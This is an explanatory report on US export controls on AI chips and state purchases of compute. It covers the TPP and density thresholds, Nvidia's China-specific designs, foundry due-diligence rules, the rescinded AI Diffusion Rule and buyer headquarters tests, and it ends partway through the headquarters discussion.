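# Export controls on AI chips and the disclosure of states' purchases of computing power

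## AI chips, state demand for them, and the law that restricts their sale

Export controls on AI chips restrict who abroad may buy the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. The United States has had these controls since October 2022. They are aimed mainly at China and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and cover chips made in foreign factories as well as American ones. They also partly address the renting of chips. Since January 2026, a seller who wants a more favourable review of certain chips for China must affirm that no military user will get remote access to them, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

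The subject raises a legal question about who may buy AI chips and on what terms, and a question of evidence about who can tell how many chips a state has when it buys them. The answers depend on each other, because an official cannot apply the law to an order without knowing who is behind it.

### What the chips do and who can make them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Most are descended from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first made to draw images on screens. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it means repeatedly multiplying tables of numbers. Most of these multiplications can be done at the same time, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units does them much faster than an ordinary processor. The units sit idle if numbers reach them too slowly, so designers place stacks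 of fast "high-bandwidth" memory beside the processor.

A large model needs many such chips, partly because it does not fit on one. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator since 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, and training requires more memory for working data. Time is a harder limit than memory. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A training run of 10^25 operations would take one chip about 800 years. Ten thousand chips could finish it in about a month if fast links let them exchange results throughout. Computing power, usually called compute, depends on the number of chips as well as their speed.

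Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the leading accelerators on general sale, but neither owns a factory that can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce an international AI agreement, describes the suppliers that such chips depend on. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins processor to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today, and probably will be for some years, because it would have to be so large and complex. A government with influence over these few firms can therefore restrict the supply of chips at its source, which it could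 not do with ordinary software.

### Why states want compute

Strategic compute is compute that a state buys or secures for military, intelligence or national AI purposes. The military uses are the best documented, because the United States has had to name them to justify its controls. In its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security said it believed China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and signals intelligence, to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to watch its own citizens.

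How much an extra computer adds to a weapons programme depends on what the programme already has. *Export Controls* (1998), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported an Energy Department study which concluded that powerful computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so much, and a new nuclear state could design its simple first weapons on personal computers. Simulation needs data from real explosions. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that a country with such data can replace some tests with simulation and so hide its progress from outsiders.

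In 1998 the Commerce Department, which now runs the AI chip controls, told the GAO that computing power was a secondary matter for many military purposes and not a "choke point" for arms production. When the GAO asked for the research behind this, Commerce cited a single Stanford study from 1995. The Defense Department held the opposite view. The GAO complained that, except for nuclear weapons, nobody in the executive branch had worked out which countries would use which machines for what purposes.

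States also want compute for science and industry. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) mentioned a possible national resource that would open advanced AI computing to any researcher in the United States, and $52 billion in public money for semiconductor manufacturing and research. Gulf governments have negotiated with Washington for access to American chips as part of their investment plans. Export rules are hard to write because all these buyers want the same product, and a cluster that a ministry buys for its universities can also run a weapons simulation.

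### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The statute that had authorized the EAR expired in August 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the 2018 law has no expiry date.

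A licence is permission from BIS for a particular transaction. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS keeps a control list of items and an Entity List of organisations that may not receive specified goods without a licence. The EAR also cover re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfer within a foreign country. Under "foreign direct product" rules, they cover some goods that never enter the United States, such as chips made in Taiwan, if the maker relied on certain American technology, software or equipment.

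*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, sets out the timetable for license applications. BIS has nine days for an initial review, after which it may refer the application to other agencies, usually the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. They have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes up through two committees, and BIS must settle it or send it to the president within 90 days of receiving the application.

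Licensing is slower in practice, at least for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives an average of 62 days for about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025. CSIS surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026, and 56 percent of them reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Both figures may be right, because the official average covers every kind of controlled good, whereas two-thirds of the survey's respondents were semiconductor firms. CSIS also warns that firms with a grievance had more reason to answer. Staffing may partly explain the delays. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), the branch of BIS that handles licences had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The agency's leadership may be another cause. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that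 the under secretary in charge insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence. Because better chips soon overtake existing ones, a year's wait has some of the same effect as a refusal.

The regulations also set a review policy for each class of application. Under a *presumption of denial*, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under *case-by-case review*, they have no default answer and weigh particulars such as how advanced the item is, who the customer is and what safeguards the customer has. One chip can fall under both policies. Covington explains that since January 2026, BIS has reviewed exports of Nvidia's H200 from the United States to China case by case if the seller meets a list of conditions, but it still presumes denial for shipments of the chip to China from a third country.

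It is hard to establish how strong the presumption of denial is in practice. BIS's annual report, which is openly hostile to the previous administration, counts more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List under President Biden and 16 in the last three quarters of 2025. The report does not separate them by review policy, so it is unclear how often an applicant overcame a presumption of denial. The counts do show that a listing is not an absolute ban and that its effect can vary greatly with the officials who apply it. Some members of Congress want to reduce this discretion. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker* summarises a proposal to define the presumption as refusal in essentially every instance, and a 2026 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8284*, would require Commerce to publish the factors officers should consider.

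### Controls on computers before 2022

American controls on powerful computers go back to the Cold War. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris. In 1984 the United States and Japan, which had the two main supercomputer industries, agreed to coordinate their supercomputer sales to other countries. The United States measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1992 it required an export licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS.

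That figure changed in 1996, when the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. In the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, military buyers needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS and all buyers needed one above 7,000. By 2004, McLoughlin and Fergusson note, most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Buyers could also link modest machines into a powerful cluster, as a congressional committee found Chinese users doing in the late 1990s. Successive presidents kept raising the threshold, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records an increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 for countries such as China, India and Russia.

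Under the looser rules, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence requirement and installed them at the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. A Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a PLA weapons institute in Changsha, allegedly after a Hong Kong distributor sold it without a licence. Congress responded with a law that required sellers to give advance notice of larger exports to third-tier countries and mandated checks after delivery. Even so, the GAO found that from November 1997 to August 1999 the United States approved the export of 4,092 powerful computers to sensitive countries, including 1,924 to China, and that only 141 of the 4,092 needed a licence.

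There was a serious case for this leniency. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, recalled that strict limits had been weakening the American computer industry his agency relied on, and that the industry's health had come to matter more than an advantage in speed over any one country. The claim that foreign rivals would take the business was weaker at the time. In 1998 the GAO found that American firms dominated the market and reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in third-tier countries.

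In the 2010s the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to restricting sales to named buyers. The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015) reports Intel's account that the Commerce Department told it in August 2014 that it needed a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel applied, and the government refused. In February 2015 BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) added China's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres. The university had built the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers with American parts, and US officials believed that the machines were used for nuclear weapons work. The Register doubted that the ban would achieve much, predicting that shell companies could buy the chips on the open market and that Beijing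 would spend more on its own processors.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), by June 2019 the defence university had been getting around its listing by buying under another name and through four addresses that were not on the list. The Bureau (BIS) responded by adding more names to the list, including the supercomputer maker Sugon, and in April 2021 it added seven more Chinese supercomputing bodies. In 2015 BIS had promised to review licence applications for the four Chinese bodies case by case, but it applied a stricter policy, a presumption of denial, to the seven added in 2021 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021).

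### The October 2022 rule

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send any chip above a set performance level to China, whoever the buyer was, and BIS would presume denial for most applications. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls* (2022) recounts that letters to Nvidia and AMD in late August had already limited some of their exports to China. The rule also covered parts for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips, and it brought more foreign-made goods under US law when they were bound for any of 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. BIS expected the new controls on chips and computers to add about 1,600 licence applications a year.

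BIS said it aimed to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons, and for intelligence work and surveillance. In the part on chipmaking, it said it no longer relied on sellers to spot military customers because China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industry, makes it hard for sellers to know what a product is for. If that is right, controls that apply only when there is evidence of military use will miss much of it. Dropping the need for evidence means that civilian buyers lose access too.

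Sullivan had described a wider aim three weeks earlier. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* described the rule in similar terms, as an attempt to slow China's development dramatically or even freeze it. Under Sullivan's aim, a thousand restricted chips in a Chinese shopping company's data centre would count against the controls, but under the rule's stated aim they would do so only if the company used them for the army or the security services, or let those bodies use them.

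### Who can see the purchases

US law generally keeps licence applications confidential. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025), an act of August 2025 requires BIS to report some of them to two congressional committees each year, naming the applicant and recipient and giving the item, its value and the decision. The requirement covers only applications whose recipient is in a country under a US arms embargo and is also on the Entity List or a separate list of military users. The first report was due in August 2026. It would not include applications to sell chips to an unlisted Chinese university or to a friendly government.

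Outside researchers can identify the owners of most frontier AI chips, but they know less about where the chips are and who uses them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, that the world has 20.2 million of these chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It assigned another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown holders. It had located the buildings housing only 15 percent of the total, in a search limited to large sites. Private companies own most of the chips it could trace, but ownership does not show who uses them, since a ministry or an army can rent time on a company's machines.

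## How a rule decides which chips need a licence

BIS identifies AI chips by numbers in their specifications. Entry 3A090 on its control list covers any sufficiently fast integrated circuit, whether the maker sells it as a graphics processor, a neural processor or a vision processor. Related entries cover computers that contain such chips.

### Speed and density

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The text of the entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

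TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations the chip could in theory perform each second. A multiply-accumulate computation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third (D = A × B + C), and this step makes up most of the computation in AI models. Manufacturers count it as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

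Multiplying by the bit length puts chips with different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits it performs twice as many, 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832. If the scores differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. The entry uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims, so an exporter can work out TPP from a data sheet. The entry ignores the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" arithmetic, which skips some of the zeros.

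The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and one package can hold several. Only dies with "non-planar" transistors, the three-dimensional kind made by modern manufacturing processes, count towards the area. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding a cheap die made with an older process.

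A chip falls under the entry if it meets any row of this table:

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Part a is stricter, because sellers of data-centre chips in part b can notify BIS instead of applying for a licence. For sales to China, the government then has 25 days to decide whether the deal needs a licence, according to the National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023). Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from both parts if their TPP is below 4,800, which exempts most gaming cards. If their TPP is higher, sellers can use the notification process. Nvidia's RTX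 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, so the company made a slower version for China, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

Nvidia's published speeds and die sizes give the following results for its main data-centre chips. The last two columns show how fast each chip exchanges data with other chips and with its own memory, in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed | Memory bandwidth |
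|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4 percent above the threshold of 4,800. The A100 was Nvidia's leading data-centre chip when BIS drafted the 2022 rule, and the threshold is just low enough to cover it.

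### Why BIS dropped the link test

The October 2022 rule used the same 4,800 threshold but controlled a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Chips that train a large model together spend more of their time waiting if their links are slow, so a link test seemed to separate chips for large AI clusters from chips that were fast only on their own.

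Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which kept the full arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had links of 400 gigabytes a second. It could sell both to China without a licence. The slower links mattered less than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had assumed, because engineers can divide the work so that less data crosses them. BIS later said that chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

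In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence, and added a performance density test. The National Law Review reports that the density test was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 line, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a licence. To escape the entry altogether, Nvidia would have to cut the H100 into ten chips with a TPP of 1,583 each, and the buyer would have to connect all ten to match one H100.

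Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just under these limits. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368. At 150 trillion it would have reached 2,400 and fallen into part b. Its density of 2.9 is also below the 3.2 limit for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. To stay under 3.2 at that speed, a chip needs at least 740 square millimetres of silicon, and the H20's die has 814. The H20 therefore has as much silicon as an H100 but only 15 percent of its speed. The speed of its links, which the rule no longer counted, went back up to 900 gigabytes a second.

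### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip running a language model often spends most of its time reading from memory. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters again.

A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that in 17.5 milliseconds, so it can produce at most 57 tokens a second for a single user. An H100 needs 21 milliseconds, so it can produce at most 48. The arithmetic for one token takes the H20 less than half a millisecond. The H20 is therefore faster for this job, even though its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's.

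The H20's advantage shrinks as more people use the model, because the chip can read the parameters once for many users but must do separate arithmetic for each. On the same simple assumptions, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous requests. Real systems also have to read stored data about each conversation, which again favours fast memory. Training depends much more on arithmetic, so a buyer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100 for that work.

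The TPP score can also overstate how capable a chip is. The National Law Review (2026) lists scores of 36,000 for Nvidia's B200 and 54,000 for the newer B300. The B300 scores higher because it does 4-bit arithmetic faster, but the two chips are about equally fast at 16 bits, which developers still use for much of their training.

Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that the hardware controls focused on processors until December 2024. BIS then added part c to the entry to cover high-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports that, by BIS's account, every stack then in production exceeded that figure. But part c does not apply to memory in the same package as a processor if processing is the package's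 main function. A Chinese chipmaker therefore needed a licence, or an exception, to import a loose memory stack, while the stacks inside an H20 could enter China freely until April 2025. The government then told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and officials began granting such licences that August.

Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the April 2025 requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first included a limit on a processor's memory speed in a published rule in January 2026. That rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), offers case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, for chips bound for China with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory,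 and high-bandwidth memory is a fast form of it. The total includes memory inside and outside the package. Any memory traffic that the maker does not report as link speed must count as memory bandwidth, so a designer cannot leave it out of both figures.

These ceilings also fit existing products. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, only 81 points below the limit. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both ceilings. The memory limit would matter most for a chip proportioned like the H20, with modest processing power and the fastest memory available.

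BIS also tried to discourage new designs of that kind. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) points out that only models already on the American market when the rule appeared qualify for the easier review, which excludes chips designed solely for export. The new ceilings affect only how officials review an application. The January rule added no memory test for processors to entry 3A090 itself, so a chip with very fast memory still needs no licence under that entry if its TPP and density are low enough.

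### Chips whose performance the factory does not know

Nvidia knows the TPP of its own chips, but a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may have to rely on what the customer tells it. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse the design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The foundry may also make only the die, which a separate packaging company can then combine with other dies and memory into a much more powerful product. The National Law Review lists designing a chip and having a foreign foundry make it as one of three ways a Chinese company could get advanced compute that it was not allowed to buy.

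BIS began by putting two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List in October 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries then needed a licence to send them chips. BIS also told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product would have high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. Both measures were fairly easy to get around. A listed developer could order through a shell company that was not on the list, and BIS later concluded that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance thresholds.

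The due-diligence rule of January 2025 therefore shifted the burden of proof. Under Note 1 to 3A090.a, a foundry or packaging company that wants to export a logic chip must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip if it comes from a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or has non-planar transistors. That description fits nearly all modern processors, including those in phones. The company can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

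- The chip's designer has "approved" or "authorised" status and supplies a data sheet showing that the chip is below the thresholds of 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list attests to the same thing.

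BIS chose transistor count as the measure because a foundry can check it without trusting its customer. The foundry multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. Few designs fill all the space, so the result is often too high, and a chip with an estimate below the limit is certainly below it. In borderline cases the foundry can make a closer estimate from the design file. An A100 has 54 billion transistors and an H100 has 80 billion, while Apple's 2023 phone processor, the A17 Pro, has 19 billion. The count can also flag harmless products such as Apple's M3 Max laptop processor, which has 92 billion, but Apple is an approved designer, so its data sheet is enough to clear the chip.

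BIS put 33 designers on the first approved list, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, along with 24 packaging companies. Authorised status is easier to get. It is open to designers headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, mostly American allies, provided they have no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They must also let the foundry send BIS quarterly reports about them and their orders. BIS meant this status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have needed to apply for approved status and would have remained authorised for only 180 days after applying. Shortly before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026, partly to give BIS more time to process applications.

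In November 2026 BIS tightened the system for designers with ties to restricted countries. According to a second National Law Review (2026) article, transistor counts no longer overcome the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of five newly controlled countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorised. BIS also requires a licence, whatever the destination, when a foundry or packaging company ships a 3A090.a chip for a designer that is neither.

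The effect goes well beyond AI chips. A Malaysian company with a small 7-nanometre networking chip could previously rely on its packager's transistor count. It now needs BIS's approval, because Malaysia is outside the country groups whose companies can be authorised. Under the 2025 criteria, a Chinese-owned designer can be neither approved nor authorised. If those criteria still apply, a foreign foundry would have to presume that even a Chinese company's phone processor is a data-centre AI chip.

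The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the reason as the need to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. 이's article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026), describes the target as Chinese firms that obtain chips through paper companies abroad, and reports concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies. The rule also affects Israel's chip designers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for those with advanced chips unless they already have approval, because Israeli companies cannot be authorised.

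### Fixed numbers or official judgement

A published threshold lets an exporter with a data sheet work out within minutes whether a chip falls under the entry, and a rival with a similar chip will get the same answer. It also gives officials less room to favour one company over another.

Designers can also use the threshold to work out exactly what they may build. How much this weakens a control depends on what they have to give up. Nvidia reduced the H800's link speed but kept all its arithmetic performance, so the 2022 rule did little to limit training on the chips that China could buy. For the H20, Nvidia cut arithmetic performance by 85 percent, so the 2023 rule limited training much more tightly. But that rule didn't restrict memory bandwidth, so the H20 kept much of its value for running models. BIS took a year to close the gap that had allowed sales of the A800 and H800, and another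 18 months passed before the government acted on the H20.

A limit on each chip also does not restrict how many chips one buyer has. Buyers can link H20s into clusters, as they did with modest computers in the 1990s. The November 2026 rule addresses this for rented compute by adding up the TPP that a data centre provides to Chinese companies.

Thresholds also go out of date, as the computer limits of the 1990s did. The 4,800 threshold has not changed since 2022, while Nvidia's best chips have gone from 15,832 to 54,000. Whether the threshold is out of date depends on the purpose of the controls. An H100 is as useful for weapons research as it was in 2022, so a government that wants to prevent that use has no reason to raise the threshold. If the aim is to preserve a lead, as Sullivan said it was in 2022, the threshold can rise as the best American chips improve, and the 21,000 ceiling for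 easier review is a step in that direction. Unusually, the foundry rule includes scheduled increases. For products without high-bandwidth memory, its transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The 2025 text gives no figure for 2028.

BIS can act faster by using its discretion. It can tell a company in an "is informed" letter that a particular product or customer requires a licence, whether or not a published threshold applies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule added a power of this kind alongside its fixed limit for data centres. A letter can stop sales of a chip like the H20, which had passed every published test. But other companies may not know what the letter contains or whether their own products are at risk, and officials can change their minds without changing any rule.

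The approved list of designers has some of the same problems. A committee of officials decides who joins it, based on factors such as a company's compliance record, ownership and ability to prevent misuse, so two companies with identical chips can get different answers. But a foundry cannot reliably measure TPP from a customer's design, so under a purely numerical rule it would have to rely on the customer's claims.

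Controls work best when a letter stops an immediate problem and a published threshold follows soon afterwards. BIS did this in 2022, when the October rule followed the August letters to Nvidia and AMD within about six weeks. It has been slower with memory bandwidth, taking nine months to go from demanding licences for the H20 to setting the January 2026 ceiling, which affects only the review of applications. A company designing a new chip for China can look up how much arithmetic the entry allows, but the entry still has no figure for a processor's memory bandwidth.

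## Which buyers and which remote users are restricted

Many buyers can get a chip that exceeds the thresholds of entry 3A090 without a licence. Whether a sale needs one depends on the destination country, the home country of the buyer's parent company, whether the buyer is on a US list, and the buyer's intended use. The seller has to check all four, because any one of them can be enough to require a licence. Since 19 November 2026, the seller also has to find out who will rent the chips from the buyer.

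### Chips made outside the United States

The seller first has to know whether US law applies. For chips made abroad, including most of Nvidia's, that depends on the foreign direct product rule.

A foreign-made chip meets the production part of the rule if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose major equipment is such a product. The leading factories all use American machines, so AI chips generally meet this part even when neither the designer nor the buyer is American.

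The other part concerns the destination and the companies involved, and BIS has widened it twice. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains the first change, in October 2023. It applied the rule anywhere in the world if the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user of a chip had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the rule by having a German distributor take delivery. In January 2025 BIS extended the rule to AI chips bound for any country, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026.

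A chip subject to the EAR remains so after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to the National Law Review. The EAR's "de minimis" exemption often lets sellers of foreign-made goods ignore a small share of American content. The November 2026 rule withdraws that exemption from anyone who knows the chips are going to a data centre whose customers the rule restricts.

Companies with no obvious American connection can face penalties under the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the German firm Bosch agreed to pay $36.2 million for sending about $72.4 million of foreign-made sensors and car software to the Chinese technology company Huawei and its affiliates without a licence. The sensors were a type common in phones and cars. The penalty was half the value of the goods, even though Bosch had reported the violations itself.

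### The destination country

Before 2025, BIS required a licence for AI chips bound for countries in three groups: D:1 (listed for national security reasons), D:4 (listed because of missile technology) and D:5. These groups included China, Russia and most of the Middle East. Countries in Groups A:5 and A:6, mostly American allies and partners, were exempt even if they were also in one of the three.

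The Biden administration published a much broader scheme in its last week, in January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for the most powerful chips, whatever their destination, and sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Exempt from the licence requirement |
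| 2 | All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | Presumption of approval up to a national cap |
| 3 | Macau and Country Group D:5, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial |

The cap was 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A government could double its country's cap by giving the United States certain assurances. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Approved American and allied companies could also build data centres in most countries without a separate licence for each, if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied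 countries and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. A cloud company with a million controlled chips could have put at most 70,000 in India.

The rule also controlled the parameters, or "weights", of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published those weights. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that these models had their own foreign direct product rule, which would have applied US law to a model that a foreign company trained abroad on controlled chips.

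National caps addressed a weakness of the chip thresholds, which don't limit how many chips a country can have. But the caps also limited countries the United States regards as partners. BIS later said that the rule would have burdened companies, stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026). In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, so the caps never came into use. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

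The three older groups then became the main destination test again, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targeting Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS now treats the United Arab Emirates separately. In July 2026 it moved the country from Group D:4 to A:5 and approved the country's government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence.

BIS also added Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which are in none of the three groups. It said they presented an unacceptable risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add others. For each application, officials consider how well the country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Greenberg Traurig says BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower export control status.

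A recipient in the five countries is exempt if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review, the report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will therefore know how many chips an American cloud company has taken to Malaysia, but these details do not include the customers who rent them.

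The exemption gives American companies an advantage over local buyers, including governments. For example, a Malaysian ministry that wants its own chips for a national AI centre has to wait for a licence, while an American company can install the same chips nearby without one and rent them to the ministry.

### The headquarters of the buyer's parent

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a headquarters test in its October 2023 rule. Since the test took effect on 17 November 2023, sales of AI chips anywhere in the world have needed a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain. The test therefore covers a Chinese company's office in Singapore. It also covers a Malaysian company whose Singaporean owner belongs to a Chinese company.

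The AI Diffusion Rule made it unclear whether the headquarters test still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS had moved the test for the most powerful chips into the section of the EAR that contained the new worldwide licence. When BIS said it would not enforce the new requirements, exporters did not know whether it had also suspended the older headquarters test.

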